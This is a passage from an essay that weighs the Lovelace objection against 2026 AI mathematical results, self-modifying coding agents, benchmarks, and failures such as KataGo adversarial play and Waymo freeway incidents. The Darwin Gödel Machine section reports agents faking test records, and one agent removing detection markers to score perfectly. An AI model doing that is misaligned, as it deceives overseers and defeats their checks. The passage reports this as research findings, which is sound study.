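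The November theorem shows that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions and subtractions. For n = 10,000, that minimum is 500 million, five times the 100 million numbers in the answer, while the schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications.

The proof works by contradiction and uses a different task, checking several separate lists for repeated entries. A network of simple operations can do this by sorting each list and comparing neighbouring entries. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, it could compress many of these networks into a single network smaller than any that can do the task.

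That last step needs a theorem about how small such a network can be, and the theorem was itself a discovery. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* (2026) reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper. The theorem shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats grows faster than the length of the list. For general circuits, earlier results on comparable problems had shown only growth in proportion to the length, and researchers had not got beyond that since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the theorem separately, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone on the team had noticed its importance before publication.

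An unnamed internal model produced the manuscript. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of the lower bound for methods that do not use division. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent, so this restricted proof is enough to establish that the exponent is 9/4. The proof also rules out a competing claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2. People supplied the problem and half a century of theory about circuits and matrices. Outside researchers have since reproved the October half by their own methods.

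### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of finding out whether n on-off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. Each extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, so ten switches have about 1,000.

With every shortcut researchers had found, each extra switch still multiplied the worst-case time by some fixed factor above 1. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no shortcut can avoid this (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*). Researchers then assumed their hypothesis in hundreds of papers to show that other problems are hard.

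On 26 October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. The company's model had found an algorithm that counts the settings that obey all the rules, and so also settles whether there are any. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, gives the running time that the Lean proof establishes. Apart from constants and a smaller factor, it is 2 to the power

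n × (log log n)² / √(log n).

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the average factor per switch approaches 1, which contradicts the hypothesis.

It shrinks extremely slowly. If the hidden constants equal 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent drops below n and stays there only once n has almost 20,000 digits. Until then, trying every setting would be as fast. The manuscript has a sharper bound, with log log n in place of (log log n)², which on the same assumptions drops below n at 65,536 switches. Popular AI points out that the Lean proof does not cover the sharper bound, but either bound refutes the hypothesis.

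Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found a proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) describes the two results as independent. This makes a lucky accident less likely, though both models were trained on much of the same published work.

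People did most of the work of explaining the result. OpenAI asked Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer one before the release. The three warned against taking their involvement as certification. Other researchers soon found simpler arguments, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described one a month after the announcements.

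In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Paturi said his first reaction to the result was surprise. Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, felt vindicated. Impagliazzo said he would have preferred the proof to come from a person whose hand he could shake and who could explain the thinking behind it.

### Human help in other proofs

People played a larger part in some other results, and a smaller part in at least one. Levent Alpöge worked with Claude on his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. WFTV's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also said that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that the work had produced more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich accepted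 the proof checker's verdict but said he did not yet understand the proof. This case is closer to a collaboration than the others, and the credit is hard to divide.

People can also help without supplying any mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic published a result by Claude about the zeta function, the function behind the Riemann hypothesis. In its first responses, Claude treated the result as doubtful, possibly because its training data contains so much about how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. It reached the result after staff sent it encouraging prompts. The encouragement was outside input that may have made the difference, but it contained no information about the zeta function.

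At first, no human checked Claude's proof of Valiant's conjecture. The 1979 conjecture is about two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out in full, each formula has more than six billion terms for a 13-by-13 table. There is a fast shortcut for determinants, and Valiant conjectured that there is none for permanents.

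NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) describes the 70-page proof that no circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of a table of numbers in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the table's size. The proof checkers Lean and nanoda both accepted the proof. Anthropic wrote in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked it, and that the checkers establish the formal statements in the files, which somebody still has to compare with the claims in the paper. That comparison is much less work than checking 70 pages.

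The published results do not show how often the models fail. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 alone, according to Enter.co, but the companies choose which results to publish and have not said how many problems their models tried and failed to solve. A low success rate would matter to anyone relying on the models, but it would not support (c), the claim that a program cannot outdo its designer even once.

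### A program that rewrites itself

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine was to change its own code only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues dropped the proof and used tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model and a few tools to edit files and run commands. It then repeated these steps 80 times:

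1. Pick an agent from the archive, giving preference to high scores and to agents with few descendants.
2. Have the agent examine a record of a task it failed and propose a change to its own code.
3. Make the change and test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second test, Polyglot. The successful changes included a tool that replaces one passage of a file instead of rewriting the whole file, and a step that generates several solutions and picks the best. The gains were smaller when the researchers kept only the latest agent instead of an archive of agents, or when they prevented the part that proposes changes from improving.

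Nobody wrote these improvements, but a good programmer might have thought of them, so they are weaker evidence against (c) than the mathematics. They are mainly interesting because the agents' code changed while the language model and the loop that picks, tests and stores agents did not. The loop is a fixed program, and the agents' code is part of its data.

In one experiment, the agents sometimes produced fake records of tests they had never run, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. They measured the problem with a program that looked for special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the program with nothing to detect. The designers had not intended this, but the score they had set as the goal still rose, as the bottle factory's output did.

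### Unfamiliar games and paid work

Solving open problems is evidence about version (c). Testing version (b), that a program does only the tasks its designer had in mind, requires tasks that are new to the program, though they need not be hard for people. The ARC Prize Foundation released a test of this kind, *ARC-AGI-3*, in March 2026. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and the rules. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The games resemble one that Dubey and colleagues gave people in 2018.

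People could solve every game in *ARC-AGI-3*. In March the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup.

The difference between 70.3% and 100% came from the setup, which people designed, so 70.3% better measures what the model does by itself. The rise from 1% to 70% since March also came from new models, not from a single fixed program, and developers may have trained the new models on similar games. But the model's weights stay fixed during the test, and it still has to find out what each new game requires.

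The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as product designs, animations and architectural plans. Human judges decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. In 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

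No designer could have had each of these projects in mind, so (b) is true only if "the task" means something as broad as "do what the client asks". Anyone who defines the task that broadly is no longer claiming that programs are narrow.

### Failures

Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short on 58.7% of the freelance projects, all of which a person had completed. In the 2025 tests, the agents often left work unfinished or delivered it at a quality no client would accept, and some of the files would not open.

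Programs can also fail badly at something they normally do better than anyone. KataGo is a Go program that learned much as AlphaZero did and plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to look for KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It lets KataGo surround a group of stones, then slowly surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A strong amateur learned the trick and beat top programs with it, although human opponents spot it easily. The chess experts who kept looking at the familiar mate also missed something that weaker players could have found, but people who lose to the same trick several times usually start to watch for it. KataGo repeated its mistake game after game because it did not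 learn during play.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a stretch closed for construction. One tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

Most drivers would understand at once why police cars were blocking the road, even if they had never seen that exact arrangement. The car's program did not respond appropriately, and it was regulators and managers who took the cars off the freeways. People who quote Lovelace have this sort of inflexibility in mind, and it occurred in one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world.

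The same program has a good record overall. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. People also drive into closed roads, sometimes because they are drunk or looking at a phone. The freeway case shows that this program handles some unusual situations worse than an attentive person would, but it doesn't show that every program must.

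### Goals and data from people

A defender of Lovelace can correctly point out that people were behind every success described here. They chose the goals, built the learning methods and supplied much of the material that the language models learned from. Samuel would have said that this proves his point.

A program can outdo its designers even when they gave it its starting knowledge and chose its task, just as a pupil can beat the teacher who explained the rules of chess and suggested the game. Mathematicians had written down everything they knew about 3-SAT, but for 27 years nobody found the fast algorithm. Language models learned from those writings and then produced the algorithm, which the writings did not contain.

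The point about goals is stronger, but it applies to people as well. Enflo took the invariant subspace problem, and most of the methods he used on it, from other mathematicians. To show that people differ in kind from programs, the defender would have to show that some human goals come neither from biology nor from upbringing and surroundings. Programs also find intermediate goals for themselves. OpenAI's model proved a theorem about checking lists for repeats on the way to something else, and nobody is known to have asked it for that theorem.

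Choosing which problems deserve attention is a different skill from solving them. In 2026, language models were still clearly worse than researchers at choosing, at least by the measure in *TASTE*. Paturi thinks people can still shape the direction of research, and he encourages students to join the field. Impagliazzo expects AI to take over most of the solving while people verify and explain the results, "until next year, when AI progresses further".
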